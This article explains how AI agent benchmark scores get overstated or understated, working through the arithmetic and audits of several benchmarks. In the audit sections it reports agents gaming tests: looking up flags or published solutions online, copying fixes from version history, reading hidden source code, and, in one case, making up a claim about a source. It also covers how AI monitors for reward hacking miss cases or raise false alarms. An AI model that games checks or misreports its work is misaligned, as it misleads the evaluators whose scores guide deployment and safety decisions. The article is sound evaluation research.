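# Do errors in AI agent benchmarks cancel out? Overstated and understated scores

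## How an agent's score can be too high or too low

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and the software that runs each attempt and marks it pass or fail. The score on a leaderboard is usually the pass rate, the share of attempts, or runs, that pass. Companies publish these scores when they release a model and also use them internally. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says that benchmark results inform deployment and safety decisions, among other things.

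Agents sometimes pass a benchmark task by satisfying the checking software without doing the work. They also sometimes do the work and fail, because the checker was too strict or something broke along the way. Unearned passes raise the agent's score and undeserved fails lower it, so the errors might roughly cancel, but whether they do is an empirical question.

### One task, from instruction to verdict

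SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 from a larger collection of real bug reports in open-source Python projects. One task comes from a report that the login code in Django, a framework for building websites, queries the database even when nobody has supplied a username. An agent gets the report and a copy of Django from before the fix. It reads and edits files, then stops. The original fix made the login code return early if the username or password is missing, but the agent can fix the bug another way.

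The grader then runs tests that the agent never sees. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others already pass on the old code and should still pass afterward, to catch fixes that break something else. If any test of either kind fails, the whole run counts as a failure.

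That verdict is meaningful only if four parts work. The task has to describe the bug well enough for someone to fix it. The environment (the copy of Django, the version of Python and the underlying machine) has to work correctly. The harness has to start the run, connect the agent to its tools, detect when the run ends and call the grader. The grader has to distinguish a real fix from a bad one. Here the grader is a set of tests, but in other benchmarks it may compare the final state of a database, match an answer against a reference or use a second language model to judge the record of the run. People also use "harness" for the software around the model that lets it act. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this the "agent harness", or scaffold, to distinguish it from the "evaluation harness", and points out that a score always reflects the model and its scaffold together.

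*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reduces the requirements for a rigorous benchmark to two. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. Both halves of each "if and only if" matter, because a benchmark can violate either one.

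### Five faults and which way they push

In a hypothetical task, an agent must write a script that adds up the March sales in a spreadsheet and prints the total. The correct total is 4210.

- A shortcut: the task's author left a file with the expected answer on the machine. The agent finds it and writes a script that prints 4210 without opening the spreadsheet. The run passes and the score goes up.
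- A lenient grader: the grader looks for the digits 4210 anywhere in the output. The agent never worked out how to select a month, so its script prints the totals for all twelve. The run passes and the score goes up.
- An over-strict grader: the script prints "4,210.00" and the grader accepts only "4210". The run fails and the score goes down.
- A harness bug: the agent finishes a correct script, the connection drops before grading, and the harness stores the ungraded run as a fail. The score goes down.
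- An unsolvable task: the spreadsheet stops at February. No script can compute the total, so agents fail however good they are, and the score goes down.

All of these have real counterparts. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier runs. In SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found tests that check so little of the requested feature that incomplete fixes pass. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, a grader rejected 96.12 because the listed answer was 96.124991…. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% there at first and 95% after a researcher repaired this and other faults. The second attempt also used a less restrictive scaffold, so grading errors don't explain the whole jump. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop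 task that asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

Harness bugs can be very hard to notice. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examines an airline customer-service benchmark whose grader runs only when a conversation formally ends. One general-purpose agent tended to send a closing message and exit, which often didn't count as an ending. The grader ran on 51% of its conversations, and the harness recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the skipped conversations under the benchmark's own rule, the agent's accuracy on the 41 tasks in question rose from 0.30 to 0.43. The published score didn't reveal the error because skipped and failed runs were both recorded as zero.

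Some of the passes recovered by that correction may be unearned. Most of the gain came from tasks where the agent only had to look things up, and on those tasks the benchmark passes any run that leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that required a change to the database, the score rose less, from 0.28 to 0.33, but each of the 23 recovered runs made the required change, so these were solved tasks that had been wrongly recorded as failures.

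Other teams discard broken runs instead of counting them as fails. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, excludes them from its analysis of failures, where crashes, provider outages, login errors and setup timeouts accounted for roughly 27% of trials. Discarding these runs is harmless if the problems occur at random. But if long runs break more often, the discarded runs will tend to be the harder ones, and the score on the remaining runs will be too high.

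A fault in any given part of a benchmark can make the score too high or too low. The harness, for example, is supposed to isolate each run from the next. When it failed to do so, leftover version history helped Claude and raised its score.

### The net error

A run is a false pass if the grader passed it but the agent did not properly solve the task, and a false fail if the grader failed it but the agent did. Each run falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the agent solved the task and whether the grader passed the run.

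The pass rate is the share of true passes plus the share of false passes. The solve rate, the share of runs that really solved the task, is the share of true passes plus the share of false fails. Subtract one from the other and the true passes drop out:

pass rate − solve rate = share of false passes − share of false fails

This difference is the net error. A positive value means the score overstates the agent, and a negative value means it understates it. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs and passes 60, and that a careful reviewer finds 9 false passes and 14 false fails:

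| | Solved | Not solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Failed | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The agent solved 65 of the 100 tasks but scored 60%, so the net error is minus 5 points. That error is small only because the 9 false passes offset most of the 14 false fails, and 23 of the 100 verdicts are still wrong. A benchmark with no false passes and 5 false fails would have the same net error but a far better grader. Either benchmark is good enough for someone who only wants the overall score, but the first has too many wrong verdicts for someone who wants to study individual failures or train a model on runs that passed.

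### Shares of what?

The identity uses shares of all runs, but published figures often use a different denominator. The 9 false passes above are 9% of all runs, 15% of the passes, and 26% of the runs that did not solve the task. The 14 false fails are 14% of all runs, 35% of the fails, and 22% of the runs that did solve it. Comparing the 26% with the 22% makes false passes look more common, although there are fewer of them.

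The gap can be wide. In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on customer-service work in regulated industries, where an agent can file a customer's dispute correctly but skip a legally required notice. They counted 466 "false passes", their term for runs that reach the right outcome but break the procedure. These make up 55% of all 840 runs, which is the figure that belongs in the identity, and 80% of the runs that reached the right outcome.

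Papers also use "false positive" in opposite senses. In *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), it means correct work that the grader failed. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) uses the term the same way, because a "positive" there is an unmet requirement. Zhu and colleagues use it for an undeserved pass. A reader who compares false positive rates across these papers without checking the definitions could mistake an overstated score for an understated one, or the reverse.

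Conditional rates are still worth having, since they describe the grader more than the agent. Write s for the solve rate, f for the share of unsolved runs that pass, and m for the share of solved runs that fail. Then:

net error = (1 − s)f − sm

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent formula for language models that act as judges, and the algebra holds for any pass-or-fail grader. The errors cancel out when the true solve rate s equals f/(f + m). The score is too high when s is below that value and too low when s is above it. In the paper's example, f is 30% and m is 10%, so the errors cancel out at a solve rate of 75%. For the grader in the table, they cancel out at about 54%. With that grader, an agent that truly solved 30% of tasks would score about 42%, and one that truly solved 90% would score about 73%.

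A grader with fixed flaws can score weak agents too high and strong agents too low, because a weak agent gives it many chances to pass bad work and few to reject good work, and the opposite is true of a strong agent. Given good estimates of f and m, one can recover the solve rate as (pass rate − f)/(1 − f − m), which turns 60% back into 65% here. This all assumes that f and m stay the same from agent to agent. That is a big assumption for agents, because one that is better at the work may also be better at finding shortcuts.

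### What counts as solving the task

The arithmetic depends on a reviewer being able to tell whether a run solved its task. "Solved" can mean at least three things: the result meets the task's written requirements, it does so without forbidden help, or a professional in the field would accept the work.

The Django bug shows how the readings differ. OpenAI gave its model GPT-5.2 a snippet of the bug report, and the model produced the original fix from memory, including the new condition in the code. A recited fix still repairs the bug, so it solves the task as written. Whether memory counts as forbidden help depends on what the score is meant to measure. OpenAI wanted to measure programming ability, so it treated such recall as contamination and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

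Forbidden help can change an agent's score a lot, as METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. The model cheated, for example, by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, which is its standard practice, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When METR excluded the cheating runs, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

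The professional's standard usually lowers the true score further. In another study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review agents' code for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for how often they rejected the original human fixes. On average, the grader's score was about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers'. This undermines reading a 60% score as "resolves 60% of real issues to a maintainer's satisfaction". METR doesn't treat the result as a hard limit on what the agents can do, because they had no chance to revise their code after feedback, as a human contributor would.

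Whether a fail is false can also depend on the grading standard. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that the task's designers had not foreseen. Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer than the expected one, so the run would be a false fail if it were graded on whether it served the customer.

So the net error can change sign without any verdict changing. Of the 65 solved runs in the table, 51 passed and 14 failed. If a professional would reject 10 of those that passed and 4 of those that failed, and the rejected runs count as unsolved, there are 19 false passes and 10 false fails. The solve rate drops from 65% to 51%, so the score of 60% goes from 5 points too low to 9 points too high. A claim that a benchmark overstates or understates agents is therefore incomplete unless it names the standard for a solved run.

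### Tasks that nobody can solve

The spreadsheet that stops at February is hard to place in the identity. The agent didn't solve the task, so the grader was right to fail it, but the score is still lower than it would be on a sound set of tasks.

Suppose a share u of the tasks is unsolvable and the agent solves a share q of the rest. With a perfect grader, its score is:

(1 − u)q

If 20% of tasks are unsolvable and the agent solves 90% of the others, it scores 72%. There are no false passes or false fails, so the net error is zero, but the score is 18 points below the agent's success rate on solvable tasks, q. No agent can score above 80% without a false pass, so two excellent agents will score close together just below that limit. To calculate q, a reader has to divide the score by 1 − u, where u is the share of tasks that are unsolvable, and someone has to find out u first.

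It's easy to count too many tasks as unsolvable. One SWE-bench Verified task asks for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name crashes the tests. An engineer can do what the report asks but can't pass the tests without a lucky guess. Auditors who label a task "impossible" may mean that it can't be solved or that a correct solution will almost certainly fail the tests. If every task in the 20% were like this one and the agent solved 90% of those too, it would still score 72%, but its solve rate would be 90% and the net error minus 18 points. It would get the same score if those tasks really were unsolvable, so only inspecting the tasks can distinguish the two cases.

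Not all broken tasks are unsolvable, and a broken task doesn't necessarily lower an agent's score. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. If all of these were unsolvable, no agent could score above about 70% without false passes, but the best models have reached 80.3% on the public tasks. This is partly because some broken tasks have tests that check too little, which makes them easier to pass.

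Models also pass some tasks that look impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly call for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. If the agent passes a share r of the unsolvable tasks by memory, shortcut or luck, the score becomes (1 − u)q + ur. With u at 20%, q at 90% and r at 30%, the score is 78%. Six of those points are false passes. They bring the score closer to q, which might look like an improvement to someone who saw only the total.

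A common way to look for unsolvable tasks is to list the ones that every agent fails. Anthropic advises that with frontier models, a 0% pass rate over many trials most often means a broken task. That is a good reason to check the task, but it doesn't prove the task is broken. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) argues that a task no agent passes may be beyond the agents' ability, or the trouble may lie in missing context, the environment, the harness or the grader. Deleting every such task would remove some of the hard ones the benchmark is meant to include.

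### Why checking one side is not enough

Many audits look only at passes or only at fails, which is sensible when looking for a particular fault. A team worried about cheating reads the passes, and a team that suspects an over-strict grader reads the fails. But a one-sided audit measures only wrong passes or only wrong fails, so it can't show on its own whether the overall score is too high or too low.

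In the worked example, a reviewer who checks all 60 passes finds the 9 false ones. Any number of the 40 fails could still be solved tasks, so the net error could be anywhere from plus 9 to minus 31. A reviewer who checks only the 40 fails finds 14 false ones and can place the net error between minus 14 and plus 46. Each could write an accurate paper, the first about errors that raise agents' scores and the second about errors that lower them.

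Dong and colleagues drew 150 runs from five benchmarks, all recorded as fails, and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the runs the grader had rejected correct work, and in 4.7% the task was broken. They note that their sample cannot reveal false passes. The 10.7% is a share of failed runs, so its effect on a benchmark's score depends on how many runs fail. Rejecting correct work at that rate would lower the score by about 9 points where 80% of runs fail, and by about 2 points where 20% fail.

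A two-sided audit selects runs regardless of their verdict and judges each one afresh. It can also sample passes and fails separately, if it weights the results by the benchmark's own pass rate and applies the same standard to both. Rerunning the grader is a weaker check, because a lenient grader will usually be just as lenient the second time. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) reran graders on saved outputs and found contradictions with the recorded scores in both directions, including passes that scored zero when regraded. Partly because regrading can miss a lenient grader's errors, they also traced where the agents' answers had come from.

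Two-sided audits have to be fairly large. Each audited run counts as plus 1 for a false pass, minus 1 for a false fail and 0 otherwise, and the average is the estimated net error. In the worked example, the net error is minus 5 points and 23% of verdicts are wrong. Even with perfect reviewers, it would take about 350 audited runs before a 95% confidence interval could be expected to exclude zero. In an audit of 100 runs, the errors could easily appear to cancel when they don't.

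Zhu and colleagues estimate that scores on some agent benchmarks are off by up to 100% in relative terms, with some too high and others too low. This leaves open how large the net error on a major benchmark is once both kinds of error are counted, whether it varies between benchmarks or between agents on the same benchmark, and whether it changes as models grow stronger.

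## Audits of runs that were marked as passes

An audit of passes can only lower a score. In July 2026, the security company Dreadnode published one for Cybench, a hacking benchmark made up of "capture-the-flag" puzzles. In each puzzle, an agent must exploit a weakness in a practice system to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on 23 of these puzzles, once under each of three sets of instructions, and audited all 1,518 runs.

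The agents had a terminal, Python, and tools for searching the web and reading pages. In the baseline condition, the instructions didn't mention cheating. The grader checked only whether the flag was correct.

The auditors counted it as cheating if an agent searched the web for the flag or a published solution to the puzzle, or searched the files and settings of its own machine for the answer. They allowed agents to look up general techniques. A language model first read each transcript, and a pattern-matching program then searched for signs of cheating that the model had missed. The model rechecked the cases where the two disagreed, and a person decided any that were still unresolved.

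Agents passed 210 of the 506 baseline runs, or 41.5%. The auditors found cheating in 78 of those passes, or 37.1%. Counting only the other 132 passes lowers the pass rate to 26.1%. Cheating often didn't work, since 89 of the 167 baseline runs that involved it failed anyway. The effect on scores varied a lot between models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both passed 19 of the 23 tasks, but the auditors found no cheating in 15 of GPT-5.5's passes and 8 of Opus 4.8's.

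Kouremetis and colleagues call the 26.1% a "solve rate", but it counts every fail as unsolved, along with any pass that contains a sign of cheating, whether or not the cheating helped. It therefore isn't quite the share of runs that solved the task, and "clean-pass rate" is a more accurate name. The standard is success without forbidden help, although the baseline instructions left the models free to search the web. That standard still makes sense for measuring hacking ability, because real targets rarely come with published solutions.

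### Why earlier estimates were so much lower

Two earlier audits of Cybench found very little cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), searched the past evaluation logs of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. They found that cheating had produced a successful solution in at least 0.3% of Cybench logs. In April 2026, the Meerkat study by Stein, Brown and colleagues found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%).

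These two percentages have different denominators. The first is a share of all runs and the second a share of passes, and the Dreadnode paper's abstract puts them together as "0.3–3.4% of traces". Dreadnode's figures can be worked out both ways:

| Audit of Cybench | Cheated passes as a share of all runs | Cheated passes as a share of passes |
|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | at least 0.3% | – |
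| Stein, Brown and colleagues | – | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, baseline | 15.4% | 37.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, strictest instructions | 2.2% | 5.9% |

Even with the same denominator, Dreadnode's baseline rate is about 50 times CAISI's and 11 times Meerkat's, so the difference in denominators explains only part of the gap.

Some of the rest comes from what each audit counted. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three model reviewers rated their confidence in each detection from 1 to 10. The published figures include only detections that averaged at least 5, and the reviewers separately flagged cheating that led directly to a solution. Meerkat counted runs in which the agent had solved the task by finding a public solution or overwriting tests. Dreadnode judged by intent, so it counted runs in which the agent merely searched for the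 puzzle or its competition by name. Some of its 78 cheated passes may therefore come from agents that searched, found nothing useful and then solved the puzzle themselves.

Internet access probably matters more. The agents in CAISI's examples reached the web through general coding tools, while Dreadnode gave its agents a search engine. Of the 167 baseline runs with cheating, 161 used the web. Cutting off internet access wouldn't have stopped all the cheating, though. CAISI also found that agents had discovered a Cybench flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

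The instructions also had a large effect. When Dreadnode told agents that cheating meant automatic failure and listed what was off limits, the share of passes that involved cheating fell to 5.9%, not far from Meerkat's figure. Kouremetis and colleagues suspect that other evaluations already include similar instructions. If so, access and instructions could account for most of the gap, even if every audit counted correctly. But the audits also covered different models, and Kouremetis and colleagues don't report applying the older methods to their own transcripts, so it's hard to say how much each factor contributed.

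Some audits count all attempts to cheat, including those that failed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The comparable Dreadnode figure is 33.0% of baseline runs, which includes any cheating, successful or not. Attempts don't necessarily inflate published scores. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that staff review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and that, to the best of their knowledge, those results have not included any passes obtained by cheating.

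Rates also differ between benchmarks. CAISI's lower bound on the rate was 4.8% of logs on its internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents crashed a server instead of exploiting the assigned flaw, and about 0.3% on SWE-bench Verified. Luo, Luu and colleagues audited 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks for Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data and evaluations (*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, 2026). They compared OpenAI models on tasks that all of those models had passed. GPT-5.6 Sol had at least one confirmed violation on 68% of these tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, where agents could often copy the fix from version history, and on 13% in Terminal-Bench 2.1. A task counts even if only one run had a violation, so these percentages can't be subtracted from a score.

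Luo and colleagues also separate cheating from passes that are merely unearned. In one of their examples, an agent had to identify an artwork from an online list. The page it fetched contained only the introduction, but the agent answered that the work was number 17 and claimed that the article stated this directly. The grader passed it. The auditors judged that the agent had probably made this up but saw no evidence that it was exploiting the grader, so they classed the pass as unearned but not as a violation. An audit that looks only for cheating would leave this false pass in the score.

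### How often the detectors are wrong

Most of these audits rely on a language model to read the transcripts, and the model can miss cheating or report cheating that didn't happen. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six models as detectors of "reward hacking" (satisfying an evaluation without doing the intended task) on 5,021 labelled examples from six datasets. With the same threshold for all six, the best detector wrongly flagged 2.2% of the clean examples and the worst flagged 35.3%.

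On the two datasets of long agent runs with tools, the four strongest detectors that covered every dataset were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other examples. Much of this drop came from missed hacks, as the share they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. The six detectors were mostly small, cheap models, and a stronger one may miss fewer hacks.

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report from November 2026, suggests that a stronger model can instead raise too many false alarms. It describes a study in which GPT-5 caught about 98% of reward hacking, and it gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At that ratio, only 40% of flags are correct, and an audit that counted every flag as a cheated pass would report about two and a half times the actual amount of cheating.

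How much harm false alarms do depends on how common cheating is. Let c be the share of passes that really involve cheating, d the share of those that the detector catches, and a the share of clean passes that it wrongly flags. Then:

share of passes flagged = cd + (1 − c)a

Suppose a detector catches 90% of passes that involve cheating and wrongly flags 2% of those that don't. If 37% of passes involve cheating, it flags about 35%, which is close to the true rate. If only 0.3% do, it flags about 2.3%, and almost nine in ten of those flags are wrong. Anyone measuring rare cheating therefore has to require strong evidence before flagging a pass, and so misses more of the cheating. This is a good reason to treat CAISI's 0.3% as a lower bound, as CAISI does.

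Dreadnode's 37.1% is more robust, but it could still be too high or too low. Human review of the doubtful cases should have removed many false alarms, but the pipeline automatically accepted a run as clean when the model and the pattern-matching program both classified it that way. During development, the researchers had noticed that the model missed evidence in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average run had about 111. They added the later stages for this reason, but they don't give an error rate for the whole pipeline. False alarms alone could explain the result only if the pipeline flagged clean runs more often than the worst detector in *RH-Detect* did, which seems unlikely after human review.

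People don't always agree on these labels either. Two of the Scale AI authors independently labelled 39 passing runs and disagreed about whether the agent had earned the pass in 5 of them, with the same person being stricter each time. Their automated pipeline matched the human label in all 31 cases where the two agreed on a finer, three-way classification, but those were presumably the easier cases.

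Two model judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, two judges gave the same verdict on 93.6% of runs. *BAITBENCH* also collected human labels, mostly for difficult cases. In the 25 cases where the human and both judges reached a clear verdict, each judge matched the human on 19. The two judges agreed on 23 of those cases and matched the human on 18, so they made the same mistake on the other five. These aren't overall error rates, because the sample was deliberately hard.

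Failed runs are also hard to audit, because clumsy honest work can look like a failed exploit. The main criterion for a usable monitor in *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) is that it falsely flags no more than 20% of honest failures. A monitor that barely met this criterion would be useless for measuring attempts at the rates AISI found. Asking the agent is no substitute, because the models AISI questioned described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

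### Would the agent have passed anyway?

If the audit is perfect and all 78 passes that Dreadnode reports as cheated did involve cheating, removing them leaves a pass rate of 26.1%. The models would have scored 26.1% without cheating only if they would have failed all 78 of those tasks. When an agent finds a published solution early on, its run doesn't show whether it could have solved the task without one.

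Let c now be the share of all runs that are cheated passes, and h the share of those that the agent would have solved honestly. Then:

score without the shortcut = pass rate − c(1 − h)

Counting every cheated pass as a failure sets h to zero, which gives an upper bound on how much the detected cheating raised the score. The value of h doesn't affect whether a particular run earned its pass, because a cheated pass is a false pass either way. It matters when the score is read as a measure of what the agent can do, which is how most people read it.

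Benchmark operators handle cheating in different ways. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, has given flagged Terminal-Bench attempts a score of zero since August 2026, according to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026). Kouremetis and colleagues note that Anthropic excluded cheated trials from the software engineering scores it published for Claude Opus 4.7. Excluding trials gives an accurate score only if the agent would have done as well on the excluded tasks as on the rest. Dropping all 167 runs with cheating from Dreadnode's baseline would give a score of 38.9%, nearly 13 points above the clean-pass rate.

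The other two sets of instructions in the Dreadnode study give some idea of which is closer. The standard version told agents to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look for the flag or a solution elsewhere. The severe version added the threat of automatic failure.

| Instructions | Runs | Passes | Clean passes | Pass rate | Clean-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of cheating | 506 | 210 | 132 | 41.5% | 26.1% |
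| Standard | 483 | 204 | 174 | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 506 | 185 | 174 | 36.6% | 34.4% |

(The standard row leaves out Grok 4.20, which ended most of those runs without doing anything.)

Clean passes rose by 8 to 10 percentage points when agents were told not to cheat, so the models could solve many of the tasks they had cheated on. If the severe condition is a fair measure of honest ability, the baseline score was about 7 points too high. Counting every cheated pass as a failure makes the baseline look more than 15 points too high.

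Claude Opus 4.8 is the extreme case. At baseline it had 8 clean passes and 11 cheated ones, and the paper describes its score as inflated by a factor of 2.4. Under the standard instructions it passed 20 tasks cleanly, so its original total of 19 was about right. GPT-5.4 originally passed 10 tasks, 2 of them cleanly, and the paper calls its score inflated by a factor of five. Under the standard instructions it had 9 clean passes.

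The results for individual models are noisy because each model tried each task only once per condition. The researchers estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about 4 of the 23 tasks through chance alone. Instructions not to cheat may also affect clean passes. Opus 4.8 had no cheated passes in either condition, but its clean passes fell from 20 to 14 under the severe version of the warning. The drop could be noise or a side effect of the warning. The effect of instructions also varies across benchmarks. Kouremetis and colleagues cite CTFusion, another capture-the-flag benchmark, where an instruction not to cheat lowered the pass rate by 29% in relative terms.

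It's better to close the shortcut and run the agent again. Cursor, which makes a code editor and trains its own coding model, did this on SWE-Bench Pro. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (2026), Jain reports that Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the known fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful runs. Cursor then sealed the version history and restricted internet access. The score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to gmagazine's account of the study.

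That is a large drop, but far smaller than the audit alone would suggest. If 63% of the passes behind the 87.1% were retrieved, they make up about 55 percentage points, and counting them all as failures would put the score near 32%. The score fell only 14 points in the rerun, so Opus could apparently solve about three quarters of the tasks it had passed by retrieval on its own, which puts h around 0.75. Hyrax (2026) reports that Cursor's rerun lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by only about 1 point each.

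A rerun has its own errors. Restricting the internet also removes documentation that programmers normally use, so some of the 14 points may not be due to copying. Closing one route can also leave another open, which would keep the rerun's score too high. Luo and colleagues found this problem when they repaired a SWE-Bench Pro task. After they blocked the recorded route to the protected material, replaying the old exploit failed, but in one of seven fresh runs the agent still read the material from a second copy on the machine. They removed that copy, and in a later set of runs the agent passed honestly once and never accessed the material.

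The value of h can also be much lower than 0.75. In another task the auditors repaired, models had to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot, and three had originally passed by finding the description online. The auditors blocked network access and gave each model three new attempts. Only one of the nine attempts passed, and the auditors judged it legitimate. *Kepler* (2026), a paper on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of games, reports a case in between. An agent that had read the source code of its game scored a perfect 100, and a clean rerun scored 46.91, so giving the original run a zero would have been almost as misleading as leaving it at 100.

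*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines inflation as the score obtained through a shortcut minus the score on the same task without it, and leaves inflation unmeasured when no defensible comparison exists. Under its rules, an agent that opens a hidden file but doesn't use it has not inflated its score. The paper's paired comparisons show inflation of 0.45 to 1.00, where 1 is full marks. These are cases where a shortcut clearly worked, so they show how wrong a single result can be but provide little evidence about a benchmark's average.

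### Passing patches that don't fix the bug

An agent can also pass despite an honest mistake that the tests don't catch. Several studies have looked for such mistakes on SWE-bench Verified by running stronger tests on patches (sets of code changes) that had already passed. By their standard, a patch is correct if it does what the bug report asks without breaking anything else, even if the agent copied it.

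*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests. When an agent's patch and the original human fix behaved differently on a new test, two of the researchers reviewed the case. One task required Seaborn, a plotting library, to fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test covered only points where both coordinates were missing. An agent's patch passed that test but raised an error when only one coordinate was missing.

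The extra tests, together with repairs to the software that reads the test results, exposed 345 wrong patches that had counted as passes, 169 of them on SWE-bench Verified. The paper found that 15.7% of passing patches were wrong, but that figure covers only the 26 tasks where the team had found weak tests, about 5% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Even if every agent had passed all 26, weak tests would have raised the average score by only about 0.8 percentage points.

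*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined three coding agents that scored between 53.0% and 62.2%. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developers changed when they fixed the bug. When Wang and colleagues ran all the test files in each project, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. This alone lowered the scores by 4.5 percentage points on average.

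They then had a language model write tests to find cases where an agent's patch and the human fix behaved differently. The tests found a difference for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't tell for the other 51, two thirds of the sample.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, an algebra library. Creating a point with automatic evaluation switched off produced an error about imaginary coordinates, although the coordinates were real. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error, but it also made the library accept imaginary coordinates.

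Wang and colleagues estimate that scores were a little over 6 points too high, extrapolating from the patches that were certainly wrong. If every patch that behaved differently were wrong, the scores would fall by about 17 points. Much of the gap between these figures comes from bug reports that don't specify what the code should do in unusual cases, so more testing can't settle whether the patches handle those cases correctly.

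*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a successor to *UTBoost*, added tests for code the old tests never reached, and generated plausible but wrong patches to find further gaps. This strengthened the tests for half of the benchmark's tasks. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the top 30 agents' passing patches, which is near the top of the range these audits found, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

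The low estimate from *UTBoost* therefore probably reflects the limits of its tests, which found far fewer weak tasks. But more rejections don't necessarily make an estimate more accurate, because tests also reject correct patches if they require the original fix's behaviour where the bug report doesn't specify any. Given how many patches Wang and colleagues couldn't classify, some of the 19.78% may be correct under another reasonable reading of the bug report. An overstatement of several points on SWE-bench Verified looks well supported, but the 16-point figure depends more on how one reads the bug reports.

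### Patches that maintainers would reject

A patch can fix the bug and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found a gap of about 24 percentage points between the grader's scores and the maintainers'. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

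Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. Without this adjustment, the average gap would have been 34.9 points. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as inconsistent about agents' patches as about human ones, which may not be true if the agents' patches have different faults.

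Maintainers rejected some patches for style problems, such as verbose code or ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem. Strictness about style doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. When METR counted a patch as good if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the unadjusted gap was still 23.8 points.

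The review conditions could have pushed the results in either direction. METR told maintainers that the patches had passed automated tests and asked them to overlook missing tests in the patches themselves, both of which favoured the agents. But the maintainers were judging old bugs without their usual automated checks, and the agents couldn't respond to comments.

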